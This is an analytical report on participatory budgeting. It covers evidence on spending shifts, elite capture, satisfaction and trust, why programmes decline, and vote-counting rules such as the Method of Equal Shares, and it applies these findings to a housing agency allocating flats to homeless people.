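New York's records show which neighbourhoods got the money. Each of the 51 city council members receives about $5 million a year for building projects in their own district. Members who join the programme let residents vote on 20 to 50 percent of that money.

*Shifting priorities with participatory budgeting* (Hagelskamp, Silliman and colleagues, 2020) compared districts with and without the programme from 2009 to 2018. *Shifting Priorities*, a summary of that work by Hagelskamp and Schleifer, gives the changes in dollars. On average, an adopting district spent about $300,000 more a year on schools, $250,000 more on public housing and $100,000 more on streets and traffic. It spent almost $350,000 less on parks and recreation and about $200,000 less on housing preservation and development. The public housing figure matters most for this question because public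 housing is home to the city's poorest tenants, whereas preservation and development serves people on low to middle incomes.

Calabrese, Williams and Gupta used the same records in *Does Participatory Budgeting Alter Public Spending?* and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that districts that adopted participatory budgeting funded more and smaller projects but did not shift money between kinds of spending. They think this looks like patronage, with council members spreading favours among more groups, though they add that a typical limit of $1 million per district would keep projects small anyway.

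The findings differ partly because the researchers grouped spending differently. Calabrese and colleagues counted public housing together with preservation and development. Combining a gain of $250,000 with a loss of $200,000 leaves a net gain of $50,000, or 1 percent of a member's budget, which would be very hard to detect. Hagelskamp and Schleifer are right to count public housing separately, since the question is who benefits. But money for public housing does not necessarily fund what tenants want. Much of the early demand was for security cameras, which made some residents feel safer and others feel watched.

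Comparing neighbourhoods by income is a more direct test than comparing spending categories. Shybalkina and Bifulco (2019), in *Does Participatory Budgeting Change the Share of Public Funding*, sorted census tracts (small neighbourhood units) by income. They then compared changes in funding in districts that adopted participatory budgeting with changes in districts that adopted it later. Adopting districts increased funding in the next-to-lowest income tracts but did not redirect money to the lowest. The programme also moved no money from rich districts to poor ones, because residents could only vote on their own district's funds.

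A 2017 study by Grillos, cited by Campbell and colleagues, found that parts of Solo, Indonesia, with more low-income households were less likely to benefit from participatory budgeting. In Peru, where the process is compulsory, an analysis of 219 districts found no improvement in water services. These results are a useful check on the Brazilian ones because neither place had Porto Alegre's combination of a committed governing party, a growing investment budget and a formula that favoured underserved regions.

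Strong evaluations are rare. A review by Campbell and colleagues screened 1,458 references and found 37 evaluations, of which 23 were case studies and 19 came from Brazil. Only five quantitative studies, all Brazilian, looked at infant mortality, and their results were mixed. The only randomised trial, in rural Russia, compared districts that received training in participatory budgeting, districts that received training plus two full-time consultants, and districts that received neither. It measured tax revenue, participation and how the money was allocated relative to residents' priorities, but did not measure whether poorer people gained. The review's search ended in May 2018, before the New York spending studies appeared.

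Mills's review for the British government, *Decentralisation of Budgeting Processes* (2017), is more positive. It covers Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, and rates the evidence that participatory budgeting directs money to the poor as consistent and high-quality. That rating seems generous, because it depends on five studies and much of the Indian evidence concerns village planning meetings rather than a vote on a city budget. One of the five is partly a survey of who people thought benefited most, and another compares countries by how open their budgets are.

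One of the Indian findings is still relevant to allocation systems because it concerns a benefit that goes to individuals. Besley and colleagues (2005) studied cards that entitle poor households to public benefits. Villagers who were illiterate, landless, or from disadvantaged castes or tribes were more likely to receive a card in villages that held budget meetings.

### Four ways the money could move

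A formula that favours underserved areas is the most direct way to redirect money. If Porto Alegre had divided the 20 kilometres of paving in its 1997 budget by population, Extremo Sul would have received about 320 metres and Centro about 4,500. Under the formula, they received 1,985 and 840. Touchton and Wampler report that many Brazilian programmes use a "quality of life index" to allocate more money per person to poorer neighbourhoods, and that in both Porto Alegre and Belo Horizonte, poor communities received more than middle- and upper-income ones. *How Participatory Budgeting Can Improve Governance and Well-Being* describes such equity criteria as critical to redirecting money, citing research from those two cities, New York and Seoul.

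This evidence is good on how a formula affects budgets but weak on how it affects people's lives. Nobody seems to have compared a large number of otherwise similar cities with and without a pro-poor formula. Governments that adopt one presumably already wanted to help the poor, so their other policies could explain any improvement. The closest study, *Designing Institutions to Improve Well-Being*, compares the rules of 114 Brazilian programmes between 2009 and 2016. Infant mortality was lower where programmes broadened participation, expanded deliberation and were linked to existing policy-making bodies, but those categories do not isolate the effect of a poverty-weighted formula.

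An allocation system already runs on a formula, so this lesson should transfer better than the others. If homeless people helped choose the weights used to allocate the city's 100 flats, they could change who gets a flat without winning a separate vote for each household. But a formula only helps people whose need it measures. Porto Alegre graded whole regions, so a family on an unpaved street in Centro earned almost no points for need.

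Participatory budgeting may also redirect money by giving officials new information about needs. Officials who live on paved streets may not know which neighbourhoods flood, and residents can tell them at assemblies. Gonçalves argues that the rise in health and sanitation spending matched what participants asked for, as this explanation would predict. But Porto Alegre's participants ranked housing first in five of the 13 years she lists, more often than anything else, while adopting areas across Brazil cut the share they spent on housing and urban works. She considers Porto Alegre's priorities fairly typical of adopting cities. If they were, participants got the sanitation spending they wanted, but housing and urban works received a smaller share of the budget despite the priority they gave to housing.

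Participation can also put pressure on officials, because residents who know what the city promised can complain if it isn't delivered. Gonçalves's finding that health money achieved more under participatory budgeting fits this explanation. Touchton and Wampler also estimate that adoption raised the number of civil society organisations in a city by 8 percent, which would give residents more ways to apply pressure. Both findings are indirect evidence, because neither study documents residents checking a building site and an official responding. The data on organisations also cover only 2002 and 2005.

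The size of the budget limits what participatory budgeting can achieve. In *Brazil let its citizens make decisions about city budgets. Here's what happened*, Wampler and Touchton (2014) say that Brazilian programmes generally covered 5 to 15 percent of the municipal budget. In April 2026, the New York City Council asked residents of 22 districts to decide how to spend $22 million, or about 2 cents of every $100 in the city's annual budget of more than $100 billion. In *The impact of pork-barrel capital funding in schools*, Rothbart, Schwegman and Shybalkina (2021) found that New York schools that won a vote received more building money from council members, but found no evidence that their performance improved, which is unsurprising given the small sums.

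No study has varied the size of the budget alone, so the contrast between Brazil and New York is only suggestive. A vote can influence how money not on the ballot is spent. Some New York council members told Hagelskamp's team that they used their remaining funds for other projects residents had proposed, or for popular kinds of spending. Others used those funds to counterbalance the priorities that won the vote.

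## Can elites, officials or organised groups take over the process?

Yes, they can, at several points in the process. Elite capture means that better-placed people steer a process or its benefits toward themselves. They might do most of the talking at a meeting, decide which projects reach the vote, turn out a crowd of supporters, or hand out the money as political favours. A safeguard against one of these often does not prevent the others.

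### Four routes to capture

Domination of meetings is the easiest form of takeover to observe. For *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation*, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013) sent monitors to Afghan villages deciding how to spend a development grant. At the village meetings, about half of local council members gave an opinion, compared with one in eight of the other men and one in twenty of the other women. Council members had more influence than anyone else in 98 percent of the meetings, and in 35 percent they made the final choice alone.

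Officials can take over less visibly through agenda control, which means deciding what the public can choose from. The clearest case is Uganda, where participants can no longer propose projects. Wampler and Touchton describe Senegal's programmes, which have spread to nearly 90 municipalities, as consultative too, because citizens have only a limited role in the decisions.

A rule can also remove options without any official intervening. Schools were the favourite project of ordinary men in about a fifth of the Afghan villages, and health facilities in about 16 percent. Villages rarely proposed either, because the programme required them to coordinate such projects with government ministries. This requirement was presumably sensible, since a school needs teachers as well as a building, but it meant that most people who wanted a school never got to vote for one.

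An organised group can win by turning out its own supporters, which is easier when few other people vote. If 2 percent of a district's 100,000 residents vote, a school that persuades 400 parents to vote for its new gym supplies a fifth of the voters. Belo Horizonte's housing budget rewarded mobilisation directly, since a well-organised association could win homes at the expense of one whose members were just as badly housed. The organising does not always start with residents. *Marginalized Groups in PNPM-Rural*, AKATIGA's study of an Indonesian rural development programme, includes a case from West Java in which support was mobilised for proposals from the "top".

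Mobilisation may not always count as capture. The families in Belo Horizonte were poor, and organising was one of the few kinds of power they had. But a vote count doesn't show whether a group turned out because its need was greater or just because it was better at contacting its supporters.

Politicians who use the process to reward supporters are harder to catch than those who are outright corrupt, partly because they may not be breaking any law. *How Important Is Capture?*, a chapter on participatory programmes from a World Bank report, considers whether the main concern is outright corruption or more routine, legal behaviour such as clientelism, in which politicians trade benefits for political support.

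Calabrese and colleagues saw signs of patronage in New York's many small projects, but a council member who only wanted to please as many residents as possible might also favour them. To show patronage, researchers would have to check whether the groups that got money had backed the member. Any patronage should also be compared with what happened without participatory budgeting, since neighbourhood leaders in Porto Alegre were already trading votes for favours before it began.

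### Where Solo's poorer areas lost out

In Solo (officially Surakarta), Indonesia, participatory budgeting funds local infrastructure. Grillos (2017), in *Participatory Budgeting and the Poor*, tried to find the stage at which the city's poorer areas lose money. She used newly digitised records of the proposals, their rankings and the projects the city carried out, which let her compare each small area's share of the funding with its share of the population.

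On average, areas with more poor people received less than their share, although the results varied between neighbourhoods. The bias arose because the poorest areas were less likely to submit proposals. A few elected officials were in charge of implementation, and the final projects differed significantly from what the public meetings had decided, but Grillos found no evidence that these officials had departed from the decisions for anything other than legitimate technical reasons.

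A gap like this would remain even if every later stage were fair. Suppose two areas have the same population, but one submits eight proposals and the other submits two. If the city approves half of each area's proposals, the first area gets four projects and the second gets one.

In an earlier dissertation, *Participation, Power and Preferences in International Development* (2015), Grillos concluded that the least poor areas of Solo captured most of the benefits, but not in the way people usually imagine capture. Nobody had to push the poor areas aside. Their residents may have lacked the time to write a proposal or expected the city to refuse it. Spending records can show that proposals are missing but not why. The reason matters because help with paperwork won't do much for people who expect to lose anyway.

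Solo is only one city, so the proposal stage may not be the weak point everywhere. In Porto Alegre, for example, poorer districts turned out in greater numbers than richer ones. But an allocation system that ranks only the people who apply has the same weakness as Solo's process, because a homeless household that never fills in the form gets no flat, however much weight the system puts on need.

### The Afghan village experiment

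Beath and colleagues have better evidence about cause and effect, because they randomly assigned villages a method of choosing projects. The villages were in the National Solidarity Programme, a government scheme that gave each one $200 per household, up to $60,000. Each village first elected a council with equal numbers of men and women. About 40 percent of council members and 70 percent of council heads came from the existing elite.

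The sample was 250 villages in ten districts. It left out the south of the country because of the fighting there. The researchers put similar villages into groups of four before randomising, and half of the villages ended up with each method:

- In a referendum village, every adult could vote by secret ballot for one project on a list. The projects with the most votes won funding, and the number of votes also set the order in which the village would carry them out.
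- In a meeting village, the council invited everyone to discuss the list. There was no formal vote, and the council made the final decision.

In both kinds of village, the council wrote the list after consulting residents.

In September 2007, before the villages chose any projects, the researchers asked three groups in each village which of 15 possible projects they would pick for a $60,000 grant. The groups were ten randomly selected male heads of household, six to nine of the most important male leaders, and six to nine influential women, mostly relatives of powerful men. To measure elite influence, the researchers then checked how far each group's most popular project got. The table gives the percentage of meeting villages where that project reached each stage, followed by the estimated change under a referendum.

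| Whose favourite project | On the list | Funded | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary men | 64% (+5 points) | 56% (+1) | 33% (−7) |
| Male leaders | 69% (no change) | 54% (−5) | 37% (−14.5, significant) |
| Influential women | 59% (+2) | 46% (−2) | 25% (−11, significant) |

Referendums clearly reduced leaders' influence over which project came first. Their effect on which projects won funding at all was small and could easily be due to chance. A small effect is to be expected, because the typical village listed five projects and funded three, so the vote could exclude only two. *Direct democracy and resource allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2017), a later version of the paper, reports that referendums reduced elite influence over both the type and location of projects. Olken's earlier experiment in 49 Indonesian villages found that referendums had little effect on the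 choice of general projects.

It is less clear who gained the influence that leaders lost. Ordinary men's favourite project also came first slightly less often under a referendum, though that difference could be chance. Electricity gained the most, making up 38 percent of first-ranked projects in referendum villages and 19 percent in meeting villages. Yet it had been ordinary men's favourite in only 5 percent of the referendum villages. Women cast nearly half of the votes, and the first survey did not include a random sample of them, so perhaps ordinary women wanted electricity. It may also have been a popular second choice among people whose first choice, such as a school, wasn't on the list.

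### A fair vote over a biased list

The referendums changed who chose from the list of projects, but not who wrote it. In about a third of the villages, the project that ordinary men most wanted was never listed, so voters could not choose it. Under both methods, 40 percent of the men interviewed afterwards said that some important projects had not been considered.

Voting and agenda-setting need separate safeguards. A secret ballot lets people choose without a powerful neighbour watching, but it doesn't correct a biased list of options. Secret ballots would not have helped the areas of Solo that submitted no proposals.

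Male leaders' favourites appeared on the Afghan lists only slightly more often than those of ordinary men. The experiment did not vary who wrote the list, so it doesn't show how much difference an open list would have made. An open list would probably matter more where the people who control the list want something very different from everyone else.

For an allocation system, the list might be a menu of weights. In the earlier example of two applicants for one flat, A, who has the greater need, gets it whenever need has a weight above about 0.56. If a housing agency lets homeless people vote on need weights of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, A gets the flat whichever they choose. Even if the ballot is secret and turnout is high, the agency has already decided this case by writing the menu. The staff may have done so unintentionally, thinking that three sensible options were enough.

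### Leaders who know what they are doing

Local leaders might favour different projects because they know more about which ones will work. If so, a method that weakens their influence could leave everyone worse off. The World Bank raises this objection in its summary of the Afghan experiment. It is worth taking seriously because someone who has dealt with the district government for twenty years probably does know which well will run dry.

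The experiment offers weak evidence in the leaders' favour. Influential women and ordinary men both wanted drinking water most, so these women may have been pushing for something that many ordinary men wanted too. Water made up 30 percent of first-ranked projects in meeting villages but only 21 percent in referendum villages, where both these women and the male leaders had less influence. The evidence is weak because the preferences of the groups within any one village were not closely correlated.

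The case of Solo is another reason not to treat every local leader as a problem. A poor area that submits no proposals may have too few of the kind of people who would dominate a meeting. The experience and civic ties that helped people onto Porto Alegre's council also help someone argue with the planning office.

Beath and colleagues tested whether leaders simply chose better projects by asking villagers, about a year after projects began, how they felt about their leaders and the local economy. If leaders had chosen better projects, villagers should have been happier where leaders had more influence. Instead, satisfaction was higher in villages that chose projects by referendum and lower where the selected projects were the ones elites had preferred. The researchers conclude that leaders mostly wanted different things from other villagers and did not just know more.

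That is decent but not conclusive evidence against the objection. Villages had completed only 19 percent of the projects by then, so most people were judging unfinished work. The referendum also raised satisfaction after the researchers accounted for the type of project, which suggests that people partly liked having had a vote. The secret ballot weakened the leaders, but the 2017 version found no systematic evidence that projects chosen by referendum had a greater average impact.

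The answer may also depend on what the process gives out, since everyone can see a road but a leader can quietly add a cousin to a list of cash recipients. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, describes a separate experiment in 400 Indonesian villages on whether capture of cash programmes is bad enough to justify excluding local leaders.

### What might prevent capture

Secret ballots have the best evidence behind them, because the Afghan researchers assigned them at random to many villages. They also appear practical in difficult conditions. Turnout averaged about 60 percent of adults, compared with 33 percent at the meetings, and monitors judged that 83 percent of the villages they visited had protected voters' privacy. Yet Wampler and Touchton report that many newer programmes in the countries they studied are shifting from voting toward consensus. In Indonesia, for example,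 participants generally vote only if they can't agree. Consensus is close to the method that let Afghan council members dominate.

Published reasons for rejecting proposals should make it harder for officials to misuse their screening power, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Grillos could clear Solo's officials only because records showed what people had proposed, what the meetings had ranked and what the city had carried out. Without such records, residents can't tell an honest engineering decision from a favour. Research on Indonesian cities, summarised by the Communication Initiative, a network for development workers, found that the public had no part in project decisions. The researchers call access to information the first step toward accountability and see it as a way to reduce disillusionment with the process, but this is a recommendation rather than a measured effect.

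Rotating delegates has a drawback as well as a benefit. Porto Alegre's short terms and limit on re-election should have stopped a small group from holding council seats for long. That was a reasonable worry, because experience helped people win seats. But the women who spoke as often as men were the more experienced ones. If delegates have to leave just as they become confident, officials may end up with more power. Nobody seems to have compared similar programmes with and without term limits.

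Citizen monitoring mostly addresses what happens after the vote. Porto Alegre's delegates carried a printed copy of the investment plan and used it to check on construction. Gonçalves's finding that health spending achieved more under participatory budgeting is some indirect support for this kind of checking. But in Solo, monitors who compared the finished projects with the public decisions would have found many discrepancies, most of them apparently innocent, and missed the main problem. To find it, they would have needed to count proposals as well as projects. If a city published the number of proposals from each area a few weeks before the deadline, it would still have time to send someone to the areas with none.

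## Do people trust the results more, and do the programmes last?

People tend to be more satisfied with a decision when they could vote on it. There is much less evidence that they come to trust the government more, although some places have collected more tax after adopting participatory budgeting. The programmes often don't last. In Brazil, where they began, most cities that started one have since given it up.

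"Legitimacy" can mean at least three things here: satisfaction with a particular decision, such as the choice of a road over a clinic; trust in the council or agency itself, which would carry over to its next decision; and willingness to comply or contribute, such as by paying a tax or giving a day's labour. People can easily have one without the others. For example, a homeless household might think the weights for allocating flats are fair and still distrust the housing agency that applies them.

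### A vote in Indonesian villages

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) has the most convincing evidence on satisfaction. Olken studied 49 villages in three parts of rural Indonesia in 2005 and early 2006. A national development programme asked each village to propose two infrastructure projects, one from the village as a whole and one from its women. Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to choose by plebiscite, a direct vote open to all adults for the village project and only to women for the women's project. The other 32 chose at the programme's usual meetings.

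In both groups, each village's hamlets proposed the options. About 48 people came to a typical meeting, most of them officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups. The plebiscites drew an average of 807 voters, or 79 percent of those eligible.

The extra voters hardly changed the kind of project that the village as a whole proposed. Roads and bridges made up 59 percent of the choices in plebiscite villages and 61 percent in meeting villages. But people in the plebiscite villages were much happier. The share who said the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, the share who expected to benefit from it was 18 points higher, and satisfaction with the whole programme was 13 points higher.

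Olken thinks taking part caused most of the increase in satisfaction. Satisfaction with the women's project rose only among women, the only people allowed to vote on it. The increase also largely remained after he accounted for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's own hamlet, and whether it was the one the respondent had wanted.

The plebiscites had some effect on who got what. Women's projects were more likely to go to poorer hamlets, and village-wide projects moved toward hamlets that were more central and had fewer people. Olken notes that a sample of 49 villages is too small to detect modest changes in the type of project. The gain in satisfaction varied between villages. In one of the poorest, a plebiscite raised the perceived fairness of the project by an estimated 12 points on a 100-point scale, but in one of the richest it made essentially no difference, so a wealthy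 city should probably not expect the average gain seen in Indonesia.

Trust did not rise in the same way. Olken asked villagers whether they approved of the village head and the president of Indonesia, and found no significant change for either. The estimate for the village head is a fall of 2 points on a 100-point scale, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 13 to a rise of 8, so a modest gain in trust is possible. The development programme was also formally separate from the village government, which gave people little reason to credit the head for the vote.

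Villagers in the plebiscite group were more likely to say they would contribute. About 84 percent planned to give labour if the project went ahead, compared with 70 percent in the meeting villages. These were only intentions, since the survey took place before any construction, and the programme later funded just 12 of the 49 village-wide projects.

### Happier with the same road

A cynical sponsor could take Olken's findings as a reason to hold a vote that changes very little, since people will like the result more anyway. The housing agency's menu of need weights would allow this, because applicant A got the flat whichever weight people chose. The voters might still feel better about the decision, and the agency could cite a satisfaction survey as proof of success.

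One reply is that acceptance has value of its own, because people may want a say in decisions that affect them whatever the outcome. Acceptance can also be useful, such as when a village road needs people to help build it. And when one household gets a flat, the households that didn't get one receive little from the process except fair treatment.

This reply is convincing only when people know what they are accepting. Olken's villagers seem to have known, since those in plebiscite villages were 18 points more likely to correctly name the type and location of the village-wide project, and 25 points more likely for the women's project. A road was also the most common first choice among both men and women before the vote, so people at the meetings may already have been choosing what many villagers wanted. If so, the plebiscites had little to correct, and villagers were right to be content. Homeless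 people voting on need weights would find it much harder to notice that the choice between options made no difference, unless the agency showed them how many flats would go to different people under each option.

Some villagers may instead have been satisfied because someone had made them a promise. Olken describes a village head who wanted the project to go to Hamlet Five, whose support he needed in the next election. When he learned there would be a plebiscite, he persuaded Hamlet Four to vote for Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby the district government for a road of their own. People in plebiscite villages were 34 percentage points more likely to report that somebody had lobbied them. But only two respondents in the survey reported being offered anything in return for their support, so such deals probably explain little of the increase in satisfaction. They can't be ruled out,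 since a villager might not think of a possible future road as an offer.

### Paying tax and turning out to vote

Behaviour is better evidence of willingness than interview answers. Beuermann and Amelina (2014), in *Does Participatory Budgeting Improve Decentralized Public Service Delivery?*, looked at tax payments in the randomised Russian trial of training and consultants, which covered 109 rural settlements. From 2006, Russian law required every settlement to hold a public hearing before approving its budget. The trial tested whether outside help could turn those hearings into participatory budgeting.

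Officials in 22 settlements received 36 hours of training. Another 22 settlements received the training and a year of help from the two consultants, and 65 received neither. The consultants guided officials and residents through a full cycle, from collecting residents' priorities at a meeting to reporting on what the settlement had done. All 22 settlements with consultants produced the action plan that completes the planning stage, but none of those with training alone did. A housing agency that trained its staff to consult homeless people but gave them no further help might achieve equally little.

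Settlements with consultants collected about 70 percent more local tax per person than the comparison group in the following year. This may reflect a greater willingness to pay, as Beuermann and Amelina conclude, but the consultants could also have raised revenue by helping officials collect what people already owed. They knew about fiscal planning, and part of their job was to help settlements mobilise public and private resources. Settlements had also only just gained full control of land and property taxes.

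The results also differed by region. Penza already had ten years of experience with elected settlement governments, whereas Adygea and Perm were setting theirs up as the trial began. The table shows the effect of training plus consultants in each region.

| Outcome | Penza | Adygea and Perm |
|---|---|---|
| Local tax per person | +$37 | +$30 |
| Spending per person on the services residents ranked highest | +$30 | no clear change |
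| Residents' top three priorities that officials shared | +20 points | no clear change |
| Satisfaction with local services | +0.37 standard deviations | no clear change |

In Penza, people became more satisfied as the settlements spent more on roads, housing and waste collection, which residents had ranked as their top concerns. In Olken's study, by contrast, satisfaction rose with little change in the projects. Penza's residents also became more likely to report that the local administration took their problems seriously, which is the closest the trial came to measuring trust. In Adygea and Perm, tax revenue rose by nearly as much, but people were no more satisfied. Either they were willing to pay for services that had not improved, or the extra revenue had little to do with their willingness to pay.

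Beuermann and Amelina conclude that participatory budgeting works best where local government is already well established. This is plausible, but it depends on results from Penza, where only nine settlements had consultants, and Penza differs from the other regions in ways besides its local government. The trial also covered only the first budget cycle. The comparison settlements held about six public meetings in 2006, and 55 percent of their residents attended at least one, so the trial compared a full participatory budget with ordinary hearings rather than with no participation.

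The Brazilian evidence on tax covers many more places but is weaker on cause and effect. *Of Democratic Governance and Revenue* (Touchton, Wampler and Peixoto, 2021) found that municipalities with participatory institutions raised more tax than comparable ones without them. A summary of that work, *Participatory Institutions and Tax Compliance in Brazil*, puts the increase at up to 39 percent for participatory budgeting. Peixoto's DemocracySpot post, *New Research on Participatory Governance and Tax Compliance*, reports that the gain in municipal budgets equalled roughly 40 percent of the municipalities' spending on capital investment.

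If participation caused tax gains that large, the extra revenue could pay for much of what a city's residents voted for. But it may not have caused all of them, because municipalities adopted these institutions voluntarily. A mayor who is keen to involve residents may also be good at running a tax office. Research on the spread of participatory budgeting in Brazil also finds that cities with larger budgets per person were more likely to adopt it, so some of the difference may have existed before adoption. Peixoto's post also describes an online experiment with 65,000 people in 50 countries, who were more committed to paying tax when they could voice preferences about spending and learned how the government oversees public money. This makes a causal effect more believable, though people who support paying tax in an online experiment might still not pay it in practice.

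*Testing the Participation Hypothesis* (Carlson, Reynolds and Johnson, 2021) linked participants in New York's participatory budgeting to state voter records and found that they voted more in regular elections than similar people did. Official records are much better evidence than people's memories of whether they voted. Still, someone may join participatory budgeting in the same year that she becomes interested in politics, and matching her to a person with a similar record won't reveal that. Higher turnout also doesn't necessarily show trust, because a resident might vote to get rid of her council member.

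### When nobody builds the winning project

Researchers know little about what happens to trust when a winning project is late or never appears. The Indonesian and Afghan village experiments could not show this because they measured satisfaction before villages had finished most of the projects.

The most relevant evidence comes from Brazil. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* draws on interviews with Workers' Party leaders and officials who had helped run the programmes in Porto Alegre, Fortaleza and São Paulo. They felt that carrying out what residents chose had become steadily harder. Cities could still pave a street or build a sidewalk, but projects that required expropriating land or finding money from another level of government often could not be finished before the mayor's term ended. The paper argues that residents became frustrated and that mayors stopped seeing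 an electoral reward.

This is plausible, but it is mostly the view of people on the government's side, and the researchers did not measure residents' trust. Porto Alegre gives it some indirect support, because few residents came to meetings after the city failed to deliver in the first year, and thousands came once it began to build. But those who stayed away may have lost trust in the city, or they may have decided the meetings weren't worth their time.

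A delay would be easier to hide in an allocation system than in a street-paving project. If the housing agency agreed to new weights and then took two years to put them into the software, the households on the list would have no visible evidence of the delay.

### Why Brazilian cities gave it up

Participatory budgeting peaked in Brazil in 2004, when 137 cities had a programme, and then declined steadily. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* tests one explanation, that cities lost freedom over their spending. Residents can only direct money that the law has not already committed, and most of that is for investment. From the late 1990s, new laws imposed stricter financial discipline on local governments and required them to spend set amounts on health and education. By one estimate, the main fiscal law directly reduced municipal investment by 21.7 percent between 1998 and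 2004. The rules protecting health spending may also have hurt participatory budgeting, although researchers count higher health spending among its main achievements.

For each of five mayoral terms between 1997 and 2016, the researchers estimated the probability that a Brazilian city with more than 50,000 people had a programme. Their model included the mayor's party, the city's population, its budget per person, the share of its budget spent on investment, and whether it had a programme in the previous term.

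Cities that spent more of their budget on investment were more likely to keep an existing programme, but no more likely to start one. One possible explanation is that mayors began with high hopes and gave up when they couldn't deliver. A simpler one is that a city with almost nothing to invest has almost nothing for residents to vote on, so it cancels the vote before anyone is disappointed. The model doesn't measure delays, frustration or votes gained, so the finding supports the claim that tight budgets endanger these programmes but doesn't establish that they do so by destroying the programmes' political appeal.

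Even when a mayor who already had a programme won re-election, the estimated chance that it continued was only 29 to 41 percent. Older programmes were more likely to survive, perhaps because residents had come to expect them or because the weak ones had already ended.

The Workers' Party had its own reasons to lose interest in participatory budgeting. Before 2003, having a mayor from the party raised the probability of a programme by 78 percentage points. After the party took the presidency that year, the effect fell to 35 points. The party had promised a national participatory budget in its 2002 election platform, but the idea then disappeared from party documents. Some scholars think the party had used participatory budgeting as a showcase and no longer needed it. Others point to its broader alliances, which brought in politicians who were less willing to give up influence over spending.

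The researchers fairly object that programmes declined under mayors of all parties, so one party's change of strategy can't be the whole explanation. But their model already accounts for budgets and investment, and the Workers' Party effect still fell by more than half. Both explanations are probably partly right.

Porto Alegre's programme outlasted the government that created it, but in a weaker form. The Workers' Party lost the city in the 2004 election after sixteen years in power. Later mayors kept the yearly meetings but gave them less importance, and the city suspended the process in 2017. Although the participatory budgeting council could rewrite the allocation formula, it had no way to make a new mayor care about the result.

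The researchers suggest that federal rules or incentives might have saved more of the Brazilian programmes. Peru shows that a law can keep participatory budgeting going almost everywhere, but the Peruvian process brought no measurable improvement in water services, so a law doesn't guarantee that the meetings will achieve much.

### American programmes in 2026

Several US cities started or expanded programmes in 2026, while one of the older ones shrank. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halved its programme's funding to $500,000 as the 13th annual cycle began, according to a September report (Metcalf, 2026, *Cambridge halves participatory budgeting to $500,000 as 13th annual cycle kicks off*). Thirteen cycles is long by Brazilian standards. The $500,000 is about 0.05% of the city's billion-dollar budget.

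Tight finances may have contributed to the cut. Chen (2026) reports in *Cambridge Proposes FY28 Budget Priorities Amid Budget Warnings* that a senior finance official told councillors in December the city needed to save $7 million to $8 million. Halving the participatory budget would cover about a fifteenth of that. Small programmes like this are easy to cut because the money isn't yet committed to specific projects, such as a playground, so residents lose only the chance to vote for them.

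*Ohio city launches digital platform for new participatory budgeting program* (Levinson, 2026) describes a scheme in Columbus that gives residents a direct say in infrastructure spending. In Albuquerque, New Mexico, one council district invited residents as young as 11 to help decide how to spend $1.7 million (Frederick, 2026, *Albuquerque District 6 voters can weigh in on how to spend $1.7M*). By October the district had completed the vote in its second round, and Frederick's later report, *Participatory budgeting moves beyond the pilot stage in Albuquerque*, treats the programme as more than a trial. *Chicago alders get $1.5 million for their wards each year* (CBS News, 2026) reports that residents in most Chicago wards can have a say in how their council member spends that money.

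The programmes in Albuquerque, Chicago and New York run through individual council districts. One enthusiastic member can start a programme without persuading the whole city, but it may end when that member loses an election or moves on. The same could happen at a housing agency if homeless people got to set the weights only because one director liked the idea.

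## How can many people's priorities be combined without shutting out a minority?

Under the vote-counting rule that most cities use for participatory budgeting, 60 percent of voters can decide how to spend nearly all of the money. This can leave a large minority with nothing, even when turnout is good, the ballot is open and the sponsor keeps its promises. Several Polish and Swiss cities have tried a fairer rule, the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project when its supporters' shares cover its cost. It usually helps the minority but leaves the majority somewhat worse off. The method is harder to use for allocation goals because a city can divide a budget among many projects, while an allocation system normally applies one score to everyone.

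### Two ways to count the same votes

The usual rule funds the project with the most votes, then the next, and so on, skipping any project that costs more than the money left. Suppose the budget is 100 and there are ten voters. Six approve the same three projects, which cost 33 each. The other four approve two different projects, which cost 20 each. The rule spends 99 on the majority's three projects, and the other four voters get nothing.

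Equal Shares uses the same ballots differently. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* sets out the steps:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters. This money exists only on paper, and a voter's share can pay only for projects she approved.
2. Drop any project whose supporters can't cover its cost between them.
3. Fund the remaining project with the most votes, and split its cost as equally as possible among its supporters.
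4. Count the votes again. A voter who has spent her whole share no longer counts, and one who can afford only part of an equal payment counts as a fraction of a vote.
5. Repeat until no group of supporters can afford another project.

In the example, each voter starts with 10.

| Project funded | Left for each of the six | Left for each of the four |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10 | 10 |
| First majority project (33) | 4.5 | 10 |
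| First minority project (20) | 4.5 | 5 |
| Second minority project (20) | 4.5 | 0 |

Equal Shares has now funded both minority projects and one majority project. The six have the remaining 27 of the budget between them, which is too little for another project at 33.

The majority could fairly complain about this, because the six were entitled to 60 and got 33, while the four got their full 40. Much of the problem is the size of the projects. If the majority's projects had cost 30 each, the six could have bought two, and both groups would have spent their full share.

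### The money left over

The basic Method of Equal Shares often leaves money unspent. Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues (2024), in *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending*, find that it spends only 45 percent of the budget on average in real votes. *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* reports 60 to 70 percent in simulations with Warsaw's ballots. The main cause is voters who approve very few projects, since their shares go unspent if those projects lose. In the Warsaw simulations, the method spent more than 90 percent when it counted only voters who had approved at least eight projects.

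The standard remedy is to raise everyone's paper share a little at a time, rerun the count, and stop just before the winning projects would cost more than the real budget. That can't help in the ten-voter example, because a share of 11 would let the six voters buy a second project and bring the total to 106, which is over budget. The city could instead add the unspent 27 to next year's budget or spend it on something flexible, as Chicago once did with pothole repairs.

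A worse problem with Equal Shares is that it can leave most voters with nothing. In a 2020 vote in the Helenka district of Zabrze, Poland, 403 voters backed a sports facility that cost the entire budget of 310,000, and 11 backed a plant sculpture for 6,000. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues calculate that Equal Shares would have funded the sculpture, leaving too little for the facility that 97 percent of voters wanted. They found no comparable case where every project cost less than 30 percent of the budget. A cap on project costs might therefore prevent this, but it would also rule out some popular projects.

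A city could also compare the results of both rules and choose the one that more voters prefer. Helenka's sports facility would then be funded. In the ten-voter example, however, this would return all the money to the six.

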